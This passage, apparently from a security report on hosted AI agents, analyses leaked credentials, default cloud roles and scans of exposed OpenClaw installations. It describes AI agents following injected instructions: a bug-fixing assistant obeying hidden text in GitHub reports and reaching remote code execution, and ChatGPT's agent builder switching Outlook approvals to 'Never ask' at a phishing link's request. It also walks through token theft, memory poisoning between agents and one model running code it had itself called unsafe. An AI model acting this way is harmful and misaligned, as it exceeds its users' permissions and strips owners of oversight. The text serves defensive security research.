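Ganesan calls credentials "ambient" when the agent, its child processes and other code on the machine can all read them and use them from anywhere. The connection string becomes ambient once OpenClaw saves it, if the database accepts outside connections. Controls inside the agent have another weakness, because content that subverts the agent can subvert them too. OpenClaw's redaction has this weakness because a shell command can bypass it by opening the file directly.

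Over-broad scope is the most obvious failure here. The agent needs to look up orders, but the string opens every table and never expires. The remaining class is missing attribution, where a service can't distinguish an agent's actions from those of the person it works for. The shop's database can't distinguish the agent from the website because both use the same account, so its records don't identify which of them exported the customer table.

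An encrypted store solves part of the ambient-credential problem but does little about the other three. A proxy solves more of it, and its rules can hold even when the agent has been hijacked. Separate accounts are an older remedy for scope and attribution, and they need no agent technology. The owner could have created a database account for the agent with permission to read only the orders table. This takes a few minutes for someone who knows how, but a one-click setup never prompts the owner to create one.

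The classes describe how credentials fail but not how often, because Ganesan picked the five incidents to illustrate different mechanisms. A support agent in a small shop may face a different mix of problems. The classes also leave out cases where the owner doesn't know which keys the agent has.

### Counts of static and leaked keys

Ganesan cites two counts to show that static keys, which stay the same until someone replaces them, are still the norm in agent tooling. Both counts come from companies that sell credential management products.

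For Astrix, Skverer surveyed the credentials that tool servers require. Skverer searched GitHub for MCP servers and downloaded the README file, a project's introductory documentation, from 5,205 repositories. A language model read each file and judged whether the project was a real server, what kind of credential it used and how it received that credential. Skverer reports that 88% of servers require credentials, 53% rely on static API keys or access tokens, and 8.5% use OAuth. Among servers that use API keys, 79% get them from environment variables.

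The sample contains roughly 3,600 servers, not the 5,205 Ganesan describes, because about 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server. The 88% figure is also less reliable than it looks. It matches the sum of the servers using static keys, those using OAuth, and another 26.4% for which the model detected a mention of credentials but couldn't identify the type. Skverer warns that the model was likely to misclassify whether a server needs credentials at all. The ratio of static keys to OAuth, about six to one, is more reliable.

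A README file shows what a developer tells users to do, but not how many people run the server or whether they have moved the key to a vault. Skverer's sample also favors popular projects and dates from 2025, when the number of servers was growing quickly. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* reports that one public directory listed 714 servers in January and 16,098 in July.

GitGuardian scans new code on public GitHub for keys that people have published by mistake. Its software recognizes the formats of known keys and uses machine learning to find less regular ones and discard false alarms. In 2025 it found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files and verified that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked when it detected them. Google API keys were the most common type of working secret (19.2%), followed by PostgreSQL connection strings (14%, or about 300 database logins).

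GitGuardian partly blames official instructions. Popular setup guides tell users to put keys directly in the configuration file, which users then upload with the rest of their code.

At least 2,117 of the secrets worked. Some of the other 21,891 may have worked too, because GitGuardian has no way to test keys for many services. However, GitGuardian's risk model classes about 10% of valid secrets as inherently low-impact, for example because they only give access to a test system.

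Some leaked keys could have let an attacker do serious damage. In early 2026 GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in public OpenClaw workspaces. One gave full access to a financial technology startup's server cluster, and another to a healthcare company's entire internal documentation. GitGuardian doesn't say whether anyone misused them.

The larger count has the same gap. Testing a key shows that it works, but not whether a stranger has used it, what that person took or what harm resulted. Access records from the services concerned could show this, but outside researchers rarely see them. The count also can't give a leak rate for deployed agents, because it doesn't show how many of the files belong to agents in live service. It includes a key that a customer types into a hosting form only if someone also publishes that key on GitHub.

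### Rotation and revocation

Rotating a key replaces it with a new one, and revoking a key cancels it at the service that issued it. Deleting the key from a file or deleting the server does neither. GitGuardian found exposed credentials when it scanned private code servers and container registries that their owners had accidentally left open to the internet. Some owners later closed public access, but in several cases the credentials still worked.

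Leaked keys often remain valid for years. GitGuardian retested credentials that had worked in 2022 and found that nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% in January 2026. It says this is because a key is hard to replace once people have copied it into build systems, container images and other teams' settings. Many organisations leave the key alone for fear of breaking something. The bicycle shop has the same problem because its agent shares the website's login. Changing the password would cut the website off from its database until someone updated the website too.

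Copies of a credential make it harder to remove completely. GitGuardian analyzed data from 6,943 machines infected by a software worm and found each working secret in about eight places on the same machine. Most of these machines were automated build servers, so the number may be different for machines that host agents. But an OpenClaw server can also store copies in many places, including the configuration file, generated model files, saved conversations and backups. Revoking a credential makes every copy useless at once, so it matters more than finding every file.

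To revoke the keys, an owner has to know which ones exist. A customer who deployed an agent in a minute often has no list, because the setup didn't require one. The shop's owner entered three credentials at different points in the setup. If he also approved access through OAuth, each service has its own record of that approval, possibly under a name he won't recognize. Neither the hosting provider nor any one service has the complete list. Even organisations that pay GitGuardian to track their keys fall behind on replacing them. Long-lived secrets overdue for replacement make up 60.4% of the problems it flags for them.

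Scanning software can find some of an agent's stored credentials. OpenClaw has an audit command that searches its own files for plaintext credentials. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner that checks agent code and configuration files for keys and other weaknesses. The scanner found 40 of the 42 known flaws in the paper's test set. One of the two it missed was a credential in a Markdown file, the format OpenClaw uses for an agent's instructions. A scanner also can't find keys that exist only on a provider's servers.

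Revocation can come too late, because an attacker with the shop's database login may already have used it to create another account. The owner would have to check for such accounts separately. If he had given the agent its own account at each service, he would at least have known which accounts to disable, and the website would have stayed online while he did it.

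## Security tests of agent hosting platforms

A configuration file shows an agent's permissions. To find out what a hostile agent could do with them, researchers deploy one on a real platform and try to reach data belonging to other agents, other customers or the provider.

A successful test proves that an attack was possible at the time, given the access the researchers started with. It doesn't show how often attackers use the same route or how many customers have the settings it requires. Testers also tend to publish their successes, so the published results don't give a failure rate for platforms. Most of these testers sell defenses against the problems they report, which probably affects what they choose to test and how alarming they make the problems' names sound. The technical findings are easier to trust than the names, because the providers have either fixed the flaws or confirmed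 that the platform behaves as described.

### What an agent could reach on Google's Vertex AI

Vertex AI Agent Engine is Google Cloud's managed agent runtime. A developer writes an agent in Python, and Google runs it in a project (Google Cloud's unit for grouping resources and permissions) that Google manages. Unless the customer supplies an identity for the agent, it runs under one called a service agent, which Google creates and manages so that one of its services can reach the customer's resources.

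Unit 42's *Double Agents* (March 2026) describes a test of what this identity can reach. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, wrote an agent with one malicious tool and deployed it on Agent Engine. Whenever someone called the agent, the tool queried Google Cloud's metadata service, an internal address where programs can get information about the machine they run on, including a temporary token for its identity. The agent returned the token in its answer, and the researchers used it to act as the service agent.

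The testers got the token from the metadata service without breaking into anything. The service gives the token to programs on the machine because legitimate programs need it. Stealing it was useful only because Google had given the associated identity broad permissions by default.

Four of those permissions concern storage buckets, where Google Cloud customers keep files. They let the holder list a project's buckets, look up each bucket's details, and list and read its files, but not change or delete them. Because the permissions applied to the customer's whole project, the researchers could read every file in its buckets.

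Suppose the bicycle shop ran its support agent on Agent Engine and kept a backup of its database in a bucket in the same project. A hijacked agent could read the backup, even if the engineer had limited the agent's database access to one customer's orders.

The token also worked on some of Google's own systems. Deployment logs had shown the names of restricted repositories where Google keeps container images for the service. The researchers could not open these repositories with ordinary user accounts, but they could with the service agent's token. They downloaded images containing core parts of the runtime and could list other restricted images they hadn't known about. They also opened storage buckets in the Google-managed project that hosted their agent. A build file there named more internal buckets, but the researchers lacked permission to open the restricted one they tried.

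Reading Google's images mostly harms Google, although an attacker could study them for other weaknesses. Changing them would be far worse, because the altered code could run in other customers' agents. Google told Unit 42 that it has controls that prevent the service agent from altering production images, but Unit 42 doesn't report trying to alter one.

Unit 42 also described a possible attack that it did not test. Agent Engine stores an agent's code in a pickle file, a Python format that can run hidden commands when loaded. Anyone who replaced that file could take over the agent. The storage permissions that Unit 42 lists allow only reading, so an attacker would need another way to replace the file.

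Data in Google Workspace, the company's office suite, was also inaccessible. To open data in Gmail or Drive, a token must have the right scope, which defines the Google services it can be used with, and the identity must have permission to open the data. The agent's token had scopes for Gmail, Calendar and Drive, but Google doesn't grant the service agent the matching permissions by default. Unit 42 still objects to the scopes because customers can't edit them. If an administrator later gave the identity too much access to Workspace, the scopes would not stop an attacker from using it.

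Google responded by revising its documentation to explain which identities and resources Vertex AI uses. It also recommended that customers supply their own service account with narrower permissions, and changed the deployment process in its agent development kit, so Unit 42's original code may no longer work. Unit 42 doesn't report that Google narrowed the default permissions.

The test's main limitation is that the researchers wrote the malicious tool themselves, so it measures how far a compromise can reach but not how hard it is to compromise an agent. In a real attack of this kind, a customer would have to deploy an agent that someone else had tampered with, which Unit 42 considers plausible now that developers share ready-made agents. Prompt injection might also work against an agent that nobody has tampered with, if its tools can run code or request internal addresses, but Unit 42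 didn't test that.

### An employee's route to the same identity

Two months earlier, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) of the security company XM Cyber had obtained the same service agent's token without deploying a new agent. The attack in *Double Agent* starts with the access of an employee who is allowed to update an existing agent. They hid code in a currency conversion tool that would open a remote connection to the machine running it, then updated the agent. When a query triggered the tool, they gained control of that machine and requested the token from the metadata service.

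An update normally involves uploading the new code to a storage bucket, which requires storage permissions in the project. But the platform accepted code from a public bucket in any account, so the employee didn't need those permissions. After the update, the employee could read every bucket in the project and the agents' chat sessions and memories. Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack, in which a person with little authority gets a program with more authority to act for them.

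Shparaga and Hasson also tested Ray on Vertex AI, a service that spreads computing jobs over many machines. It isn't an agent host, but it relies on service agents in the same way. An account with only the read-only "Viewer" role could use Google's web console to open a command line with full administrator rights on the cluster's main machine. From there the researchers obtained a token that could read and write storage buckets and data in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The token's identity also had permission to obtain tokens for other identities, but the token's narrow scope blocked this. On Agent Engine, the missing Workspace permission limited the damage instead.

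Google replied that the services were "working as intended" and forwarded the report to its product team. This is defensible for Agent Engine. Anyone with permission to change an agent's code can presumably make it do whatever its identity allows, so a company should give that permission only to people it trusts with that much access. The defense is much weaker for Ray, because an administrator who gives a colleague a role called "Viewer" would not expect the colleague to be able to change data.

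### The role that Amazon's toolkit creates

In April 2026, Unit 42 published "Agent God Mode", an analysis of the execution role that AWS's starter toolkit creates by default for agents on AgentCore. The role's main policy statements contain wildcard permissions, which cover every resource of a type instead of named ones.

| What the role lets an agent do | On which resources | What an attacker gains |
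|---|---|---|
| Download container images | Every image repository in the account | The code and files of other agents and of unrelated applications |
| Read and write agent memory | Every memory store | Other agents' conversations, and a way to plant false records |
| Use code interpreters | Every interpreter | Whatever the interpreter's own role permits |
| Invoke agents | Every agent runtime | Other agents' tools and data, through prompts |

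AgentCore runs agents from container images. An agent's role needs access to its own image, but this role can also download all the others. An image usually contains an application's source code, and sometimes configuration or keys that a developer left inside.

The memory permission allows both reading and writing, so an attacker could copy what customers had told another agent or add a record that changes how that agent behaves later.

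A code interpreter is a sandbox where an agent runs programs it has written. The programs run with the permissions of the interpreter's own role instead of the agent's. A hijacked agent could look for an interpreter with more access than the agent has and run code there. This doesn't help the attacker if every interpreter in the account is equally restricted. Unit 42 had shown in an earlier article how to get around this sandbox by hiding data in domain name lookups.

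The permission to invoke other agents has a similar effect. An agent that handles public questions could send instructions to one that handles accounts. If the second agent followed them, it would act under its own role. Whether it followed them would depend partly on the model.

### From a container image to another agent's memory

To read another agent's memory, an attacker also needs the identifier of its memory store. The identifier in Unit 42's example ends in ten apparently random letters, so guessing it isn't practical. The image permission lets an attacker get around this in three steps.

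1. The hijacked agent gets a temporary login for the image registry, and the attacker uses it to download the target agent's image.
2. The attacker searches the image and finds the memory identifier in a file of environment settings.
3. With the identifier, the attacker can read the target's conversation history or add false records to it.

Neither wildcard alone would be enough for an attacker who doesn't already know the identifier. A reviewer who checked the permissions one at a time could easily miss the combination.

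In *AgentCore or AgentSore*, Torkura (2026) repeated the attack in a real AWS account and extended it to all four permissions. Torkura co-founded Mitigant, which sells simulated attacks that customers can run on their own accounts. His test created a malicious agent and a victim agent, gave the malicious one the toolkit's role, and ran every attack in sequence. The whole run took about four minutes, of which the attacks took less than one.

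A single request returned the victim's conversation history, including live credentials, revenue figures and identity checks. These were presumably sample records, since the victim agent was created for the test, but they show what an agent's memory may hold. Torkura then planted an instruction in the victim's memory. AgentCore condensed it into a lasting record, so it would keep affecting the agent in later sessions.

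Torkura's activity logs suggest that the identifier may be an even weaker barrier than Unit 42 thought. They include a request to list the account's memory stores, made around the time the image was downloaded. If the malicious agent's role allowed that request, the attacker would not have needed the image. Torkura doesn't say which identity made the request, and he still describes the identifier as the only barrier.

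An owner might not notice the attack. By default, AWS's audit log records changes to resources but not requests to read a memory, write to one or invoke an agent. The owner can turn on logging for these requests, but AWS removes their contents from the log. Torkura's log therefore recorded that one agent had written to another's memory, but not what it had written.

### AWS's reply and its newer tool

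Unit 42 reported the role to AWS on 17 November 2025 and received AWS's clarifications on 28 January 2026. AWS's security team agreed with the description and said that the toolkit's automatically created roles don't follow least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". AWS also added a warning to its documentation that the roles are for development and testing.

The answer was frank, but it leaves the customer to correct the broad role. The toolkit creates that role for people who haven't thought about roles, and they are the least likely to read a warning about it.

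The documentation may mislead even a careful customer. The role printed in AWS's guide to the toolkit includes the wildcard for container images, but has no statements about memory, code interpreters or other agents. The toolkit may add those statements for particular setups, or the guide may describe a different version. To know what an agent can do, a customer has to read the role in their own account. The guide also gives an example of a narrower policy, which names one image repository and two models.

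Torkura relays the advice to switch to AWS's newer command-line tool. But switching may not solve the problem, because AWS gives a similar warning about the policies that tool creates. Unit 42 and Torkura tested the older toolkit's role, so their results don't show whether the new tool uses the same four wildcards.

AWS also explains that no single least-privilege policy fits every project, because the permissions needed to deploy one depend on its components. This is reasonable for the developer who runs the deployment, but less convincing as an excuse for broad agent roles, because a tool that has just created an agent's memory store can identify that store and limit the role to it. Where a production application has signed login tokens for its users, AWS advises requiring the agent to present one to get access on a user's behalf, and denying it the alternative permission, which relies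 on a user ID.

### Twenty agents in one account

Wildcards increase the reach of a compromise. Suppose a company runs 20 agents in one AWS account, each with its own memory store. If each agent's role covers only its own store, the account has 20 permissions linking agents to stores. With wildcard roles, every agent can reach every store, which makes 20 × 20 = 400 permissions, 380 of which the agents don't need.

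Now suppose that attackers have a 1% chance of compromising each agent in a given year, and that each agent's fate is independent of the others'. The 1% is only for illustration. With narrow roles, an attacker can reach the payroll agent's memory only by compromising the payroll agent, so the chance is 1%. With wildcards, compromising any of the 20 agents is enough. The chance that all 20 escape is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 82%, so the chance that someone can reach the payroll memory is:

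1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18%

The chance that attackers compromise at least one agent is about 18% with either narrow or wildcard roles. But they can reach an average of 0.2 memories a year with narrow roles and about 3.6 with wildcard roles.

The assumption of independence is unrealistic because the agents have much in common. They may share a model, a template and software libraries. An email that hijacks one may hijack several, and a malicious software update could compromise all of them at once.

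If each agent's chance of compromise stays at 1%, this kind of correlation makes the 18% figure too high. In the extreme case, attackers compromise either all 20 agents or none, so the chance of reaching any one memory is 1% whether or not the roles use wildcards. The company still has a serious problem, because narrow roles can't contain an attack that compromises every agent directly.

Wildcards can also link the failures of agents that would otherwise fail independently. A compromised agent can send instructions to the others or plant records in their memories, so one compromise raises the others' chance of compromise above 1%.

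Agents also differ in how exposed they are to attack. Suppose the support agent, which reads email from strangers, has a 10% chance of compromise and the other 19 have a 0.5% chance each. The payroll memory then has a 0.5% chance of exposure with narrow roles and again about 18% with wildcards, mostly because of the support agent. A company could therefore protect its payroll agent well and still lose the payroll data through the support agent.

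The calculation treats permission as if it were access. An attacker would still have to find each memory's identifier, and might be caught first.

### Penetration tests of two commercial products

Customers can replace a role that grants too many permissions, but they can do little about the machines and internal services they share with the host's other customers. A flaw in these shared systems can affect even customers who configured their own agents correctly.

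*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat et al., 2026) describes how a team at IBM Research tested two unnamed proprietary agent products for such flaws in 2025. Most earlier research had concerned open-source agents, and the team wanted to know whether products that had gone through a company's formal security reviews were more secure.

One product was an agent builder, where users assembled chatbots from ready-made tools and published them at a public address. Users could run Python code on the platform by asking the model or by writing their own tools. When the researchers asked the model to open a connection from the platform to an outside machine, it described the code as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway. The tool editor's testing screen ran users' code directly, without involving the model.

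The tested platform let strangers run code but didn't keep each of them inside a strong sandbox, which would have made this safe. The container could connect to any address on the internet and had access to sensitive resources on the host machine. It also contained certificates and the addresses of internal services, which an attacker could use to extend the attack. Files remained in storage after a container had finished, so one user might find data from another user's session. Eykholt and colleagues describe this as a risk and don't report taking a real customer's data.

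The developers had imposed few restrictions because they considered the product a playground and expected users to add safeguards before production. AWS gives a similar explanation for its toolkit roles. But users of the builder could publish an agent directly from it, and they could not fix the isolation between containers.

The other product was an assistant that fixed bugs in software projects on GitHub. When a project's owner put a special tag on a bug report, the assistant read the report, examined a copy of the code and proposed a change. Anyone who could file a report could therefore give the assistant text to read, much as anyone could email the bicycle shop's support agent.

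The researchers hid instructions in a report using formatting that GitHub doesn't display. The owner saw an ordinary bug report and tagged it, but the assistant also received the hidden text. Even without hidden text, a false error message could mislead the assistant, which often accepted the report's claims when they conflicted with the code. The assistant also gave detailed reasons for its actions when an attack failed, so an attacker could practice on their own project before trying someone else's.

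The assistant could run only commands on an approved list. The developers had excluded obviously dangerous commands, but two of the approved ones could start other programs through little-known features. Starting with a bug report, the researchers used these two commands to run code of their choice on the host. This is remote code execution, an attacker's ability to run programs on someone else's machine over the network. From the host, they could reach internal storage that held copies of other subscribed projects, including ones the attacker had no right to see.

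An owner who tags a report doesn't consent to everything the assistant then does if the owner can't see the instructions, although the development team had argued that tagging was enough. The team had also relied on the company's existing monitoring, which raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

Eykholt and colleagues had the assistant's source code and tested a separate copy of the system, so their task was easier than a real attacker's. They say a determined outsider could have worked out similar information by observing the product. Their findings about formal reviews apply only to these two products. Their team tests products regularly, but they don't say how it chose these two or what the others were like. They reported the flaws to the teams responsible but didn't name the products, so customers can't check whether they were affected.

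### One token for 3,243 applications

Smithery, a tool-server host, built and ran MCP servers from code that developers submitted. In June 2025, GitGuardian found a flaw in this shared build process that a customer could use to take over nearly everything Smithery hosted.

Each submission included a settings file that specified which folder Smithery should build from, but Smithery didn't check that the folder was inside the customer's own project. GitGuardian's researchers chose the folder one level above their project, which turned out to be the home directory of the account that ran the builds. Smithery copied its contents into the researchers' container, and the researchers' build instructions then sent them the files.

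One of the files held a token for Fly.io, the company whose machines Smithery rented. Smithery needed the token to store container images, but Fly.io used the same type of token for controlling machines, and this one allowed both. It gave access to 3,243 applications, mostly customers' tool servers but also parts of Smithery's own service. The researchers confirmed that they could run commands with full administrator rights on a hosted server.

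The researchers then recorded the incoming traffic of one server and found a client's API key in it. An attacker could have repeated this on the other servers and collected keys to hundreds of services. GitGuardian later said the flaw exposed the keys of thousands of customers. The researchers demonstrated the theft of only one key and estimated the rest, so GitGuardian's description is accurate only if "exposed" means that an attacker could have taken the keys.

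GitGuardian reported the flaw on 13 June. Smithery replaced the token on 14 June and completed the fix on 15 June. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and SC Media reported the same. Neither account explains what records Smithery had that would have revealed an earlier theft, so this is only mildly reassuring.

The harm came from two ordinary mistakes, an unchecked folder name and a token with too many permissions. A developer running one tool server at home could make both and lose only their own keys, but because Smithery hosted servers centrally, the same mistakes put thousands of people at risk. Central hosting also made the repair quick, because one company could replace the token and fix the build system. If 3,000 developers had each installed the flawed software themselves, many would probably still be running it.

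### A hidden channel between ChatGPT accounts

Customers' containers may be properly separated and still share a service. The security company Check Point found an example in ChatGPT, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*. ChatGPT runs code for each user in a container that can't contact other users' containers. The containers sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let them all reach an internal package store.

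A shared package store let any container attach short notes to packages, and every other container could read them. Check Point wrote data from one account and read it from another moments later, and could send longer messages by splitting them into pieces.

To read someone's email through the channel, an attacker first had to get the victim's ChatGPT to check the store for instructions, using a prompt or a shared conversation. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT found instructions there, retrieved email from the victim's connected Gmail account and left it in the store for the attacker, while answering the victim's question normally. TechRadar's headline about strangers reading Gmail messages refers to this demonstration, not a known theft.

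OpenAI has shut down the package store involved, and the channel had already closed by the time Check Point finished its report, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session*. Other hosts could easily have a similar channel, since any internal service that many customers' containers can write to and read from would provide one.

### An agent created by a phishing link

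In June 2026, Zenity Labs found a way to make a victim deploy a hostile agent with one click. The research team, part of a company that sells security for AI agents, tested the builder for ChatGPT's workspace agents, which run in OpenAI's cloud.

Users describe the agent they want in the builder's own chat window. Zenity found that a link could contain text for this window, and that the builder submitted the text as soon as the page opened. An attacker could therefore put instructions in a link to the real ChatGPT website and email the link to an employee. In Zenity's example, shown by The Decoder, the email offered a time-saving agent template.

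The attack worked only if the employee was logged in to ChatGPT, had access to workspace agents and had already connected at least one service, such as Outlook or Slack. Because the connection already existed, no permission screen appeared. In Zenity's test, the builder then created an agent, attached the employee's connected services and published it.

The builder also followed the attacker's instruction to change the agent's approval setting for Outlook to "Never ask". By default, a workspace agent asks before it sends an email or makes other changes. The builder then started the agent in preview mode, which uses the real accounts and whatever approval settings the agent has.

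The text also set up a schedule that started the agent every five minutes. Each time, the agent searched the employee's inbox for messages from the attacker, carried out the tasks in them and emailed back the results. The agent would keep running even if the employee closed the page and never visited ChatGPT again.

Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), the press release that accompanied the research, describes about a dozen things a hostile agent could do, including searching for files and passwords, impersonating the employee, and sending the link to colleagues so that they created more hostile agents. Zenity says that any organization using workspace agents with connected services was exposed until the fix, but it doesn't name any that were attacked.

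Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June by removing the part of the link that carried the instructions. The Hacker News' *ChatGPT AgentForger Flaw Could Deploy Rogue Workspace Agents via a Phishing Link* (2026) seems to confuse this builder with the separate Agent Builder that OpenAI is retiring in November.

Zenity blames the attack on two features of the builder. It ran instructions from a link without asking the user, and it let written instructions change security settings, including the approval prompts. OpenAI's fix deals with the link. Zenity doesn't report any change to how the builder handles security settings. If the builder still changes them on request, an attacker who finds another way to give it instructions could turn off the approval prompts again.

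## Internet scans of exposed agents

An attacker doesn't need an account on a hosting platform to reach an agent whose gateway responds to anyone. Several security companies have scanned the internet to count such agents, mostly OpenClaw installations. Their totals for early 2026 range from about 17,500 to more than 500,000, because they searched in different ways and counted different things.

### How a scan finds an agent

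A scanner contacts many internet addresses and records which ports respond. A port is a numbered entry point through which a machine offers one service. OpenClaw's gateway uses port 18789 by default, but other programs can use the same port, so the scanner also has to check the response to tell whether it came from OpenClaw.

The easiest way to identify an exposed agent is by the title of its control panel's web page, which is "Clawdbot Control", "Moltbot Control" or "OpenClaw Control" depending on the version. Censys searched by title on 31 January. Its published query includes only the two older titles, so it would have missed any panel that had changed to "OpenClaw Control" since 30 January.

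Another sign is the small icon that a browser shows in its tab. The scanner converts the icon file into a hash, a short code that is the same for every identical copy, and searches for that code elsewhere. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), an unsigned review, reports that SecurityScorecard used three icon hashes from different periods of the project, and matches two of them to OpenClaw's source code. Techzine reports that SecurityScorecard's title search found 24,034 installations and that the icon search raised the total to 40,214. Some of the increase may have come from new installations, since the number was growing during the investigation.

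Scanners can use certificates as a third way to find exposed agents. A website needs a certificate to offer encrypted connections, and the authorities that issue certificates record them in public logs. A scanner can read domain names from these logs and visit each one. This finds panels behind a proxy, but not servers that people reach only by IP address.

A scan that checks only one port can miss more than half of the exposed panels. The security company Hunt.io searched for all three titles on every port in its database and found 17,470 panels (*Hunting OpenClaw Exposures*, 2026). Only 47.3% were on port 18789. Another 30.1% were on port 80 and 18.9% on port 443, the two ordinary web ports, often because a proxy stood in front of the gateway.

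Internet scans don't find agents behind a firewall or a private tunnel. Censys says many owners reportedly use Cloudflare's tunnels, but it found no public count of these owners.

### What the totals count

SecurityScorecard found 40,214 OpenClaw installations at 28,663 IP addresses, or about 1.4 per address. Some servers may run several copies, or the scan may have counted one panel twice because it was reachable both on its own port and through a proxy. Cloud hosts can also reassign a departing customer's address to someone else. This makes it hard to interpret SecurityScorecard's finding that 549 installations correlate with earlier breach activity, because some of those breaches may have happened to a previous customer.

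None of the OpenClaw scans reports how many panels lacked a login, though that count would be more informative. Censys found that most panels it could open still prompted for a token. Techzine's figure of 23,505 "active" panels counts control panels that responded, whether or not they allowed access.

Login strength is even harder to measure from outside. *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* (Cruz), from the security company Bitsight, describes versions from before the last renaming that could run with no login. Later versions required a password or token but accepted the single letter "a". A scanner can't find such weak logins without guessing them, which would mean breaking into strangers' machines.

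Some scans count installations running a version with a known flaw. The scanner reads or infers the installed version and compares it with the release that fixed the flaw. An old version doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit that installation.

### The OpenClaw counts of 2026

SecurityScorecard published its first results on 9 February (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and kept updating them on a public dashboard, so articles give totals from different dates. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives the initial figures, while HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet* gives a later count of 42,900 addresses. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) reports that the total had passed 135,000 installations by 12 February. The figure of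 about 63,000 that other writers attribute to Censys comes from a search of Censys's data by the publication CyberDesserts. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) includes the query and the result for each port.

| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Unit | Method | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | Installations | Two page titles | 21,639 |
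| Published 3 February | Hunt.io | Panels | Three page titles, all ports | 17,470 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | Distinct installations seen over 13 days | Daily scans of port 18789 | Over 30,000 |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard | Addresses | Icons, certificates and domain names | 28,663 |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard | Installations | Icons, certificates and domain names | 40,214 |
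| By 12 February | SecurityScorecard | Installations | Continuously updated total | Over 135,000 |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts, from Censys data | Installations | Software fingerprint on four ports | 63,070 |

The last row is the newest count with both a date and a published query. Other sources give much higher totals. Penligent's *Over 220,000 OpenClaw Instances Exposed to the Internet* repeats a report that the count on SecurityScorecard's dashboard had passed 220,000. BestHub's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* cites a public "watchboard", and FeedBagel's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* gives a total of 605,904. In *ASTELD*, published in August, Li and colleagues repeat a figure of more than 500,000 from live checks in late March, when CyberDesserts found 63,070.

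Both late-March figures could be right if the larger one is a running total. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a year of almost daily internet scans for Ollama, a program that runs language models on the owner's own machine. On the last day 16,059 addresses responded, but 152,137 had responded at some point, about 9.5 times as many. More than a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day. With similar turnover, 63,000 live OpenClaw installations could produce a running total of about 600,000. This explanation is uncertain because OpenClaw's turnover may be different and the larger counts may contain other errors.

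CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell by 53% between February and the end of March, and credits owners who patched, added firewalls or restricted their gateways. The comparison is weak. CyberDesserts searched port 18789 and three neighboring ports, while SecurityScorecard's search relied on icons, certificates and domain names and wasn't confined to those four. Almost all of CyberDesserts' results, 63,005 of them, were on port 18789. If that port still had the 47.3% share that Hunt.io found in early February, the total across all ports would be:

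63,005 ÷ 0.473 ≈ 133,000

That is nearly the February figure, so the number may not have fallen. Owners could also have changed how they connect their gateways since February, which would make Hunt.io's share out of date. Only running the same search on both dates could show a trend.

The jump from 40,214 to 135,000 within days needs similar caution. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* attributes the increase to rapid adoption. OpenClaw was certainly spreading quickly, and Bitsight's daily count had grown by 177% between 27 and 28 January. But a wider search, or a dashboard that keeps counting installations after they go offline, would also raise the total. Defenders Initiative's *OpenClaw fka ClawdBot Moltbot* questions the dashboard's accuracy and suggests that it may mischaracterize what it tracks.

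### CVE-2026-25253 and the vulnerable share

CVE-2026-25253 is the OpenClaw flaw that news reports mention most often. An attacker could create a link that made the owner's control panel reveal its gateway token. With the token, the attacker could command the agent and run programs on its machine. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogs attacks on AI systems, lists the flaw as "One-Click Remote Code Execution" because the owner had to follow the link. OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.1.29, released on 29 January.

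According to Techzine, the attack also worked on gateways that accepted only local connections, presumably because the owner's browser could reach them. A scan of public addresses is therefore a poor measure of this danger, because it misses every private installation with the flaw and includes public ones that a stranger can't take over without first tricking the owner.

Hunt.io's account of the flaw conflicts with the other descriptions. It describes an address on the gateway that gave stored keys to anyone who requested them, with no link or click involved. Hunt.io also calls all of the roughly 17,500 panels it found vulnerable, although 8.8% had the title "OpenClaw Control", and some of those probably already had the fix.

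SecurityScorecard's reports give two shares of vulnerable installations, 63% and 35.4%. The second is easy to reproduce from HEAL Security's article:

15,200 ÷ 42,900 ≈ 35.4%

The 15,200 are installations open to remote code execution, and the 42,900 are addresses, so the calculation mixes two units.

The 63% comes from the first set of results, in which 12,812 installations were open to remote code execution. That is 44.7% of the 28,663 addresses or 31.9% of the 40,214 installations, so 63% must refer to a wider group of problems or a smaller base. Adding the 1,493 installations that SecurityScorecard linked to known vulnerabilities and the 549 it linked to earlier breaches gives 14,854, which is 63.2% of the 23,505 active panels. SecurityScorecard may have calculated its figure this way, or the match may be a coincidence. If it did use this method, the 63% includes installations that it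 linked only to past breaches.

The share of addresses vulnerable to remote code execution fell from 44.7% in the first report to 35.4% in the second. This is a fairer comparison than 63% to 35.4% because it uses the same measure both times. Between the two reports, the number of addresses grew by 14,237, but the number of vulnerable installations grew by only 2,388. Most of the newly found installations apparently had the fix, so the share could fall without any existing owner updating.

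### Old versions and stale images

By the time SecurityScorecard published its report, OpenClaw had fixed all three flaws the report cited. Yet 78% of the panels SecurityScorecard found still had one of OpenClaw's two earlier names, according to *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*. The analysis considers this the report's most important finding but dismisses several of its other claims.

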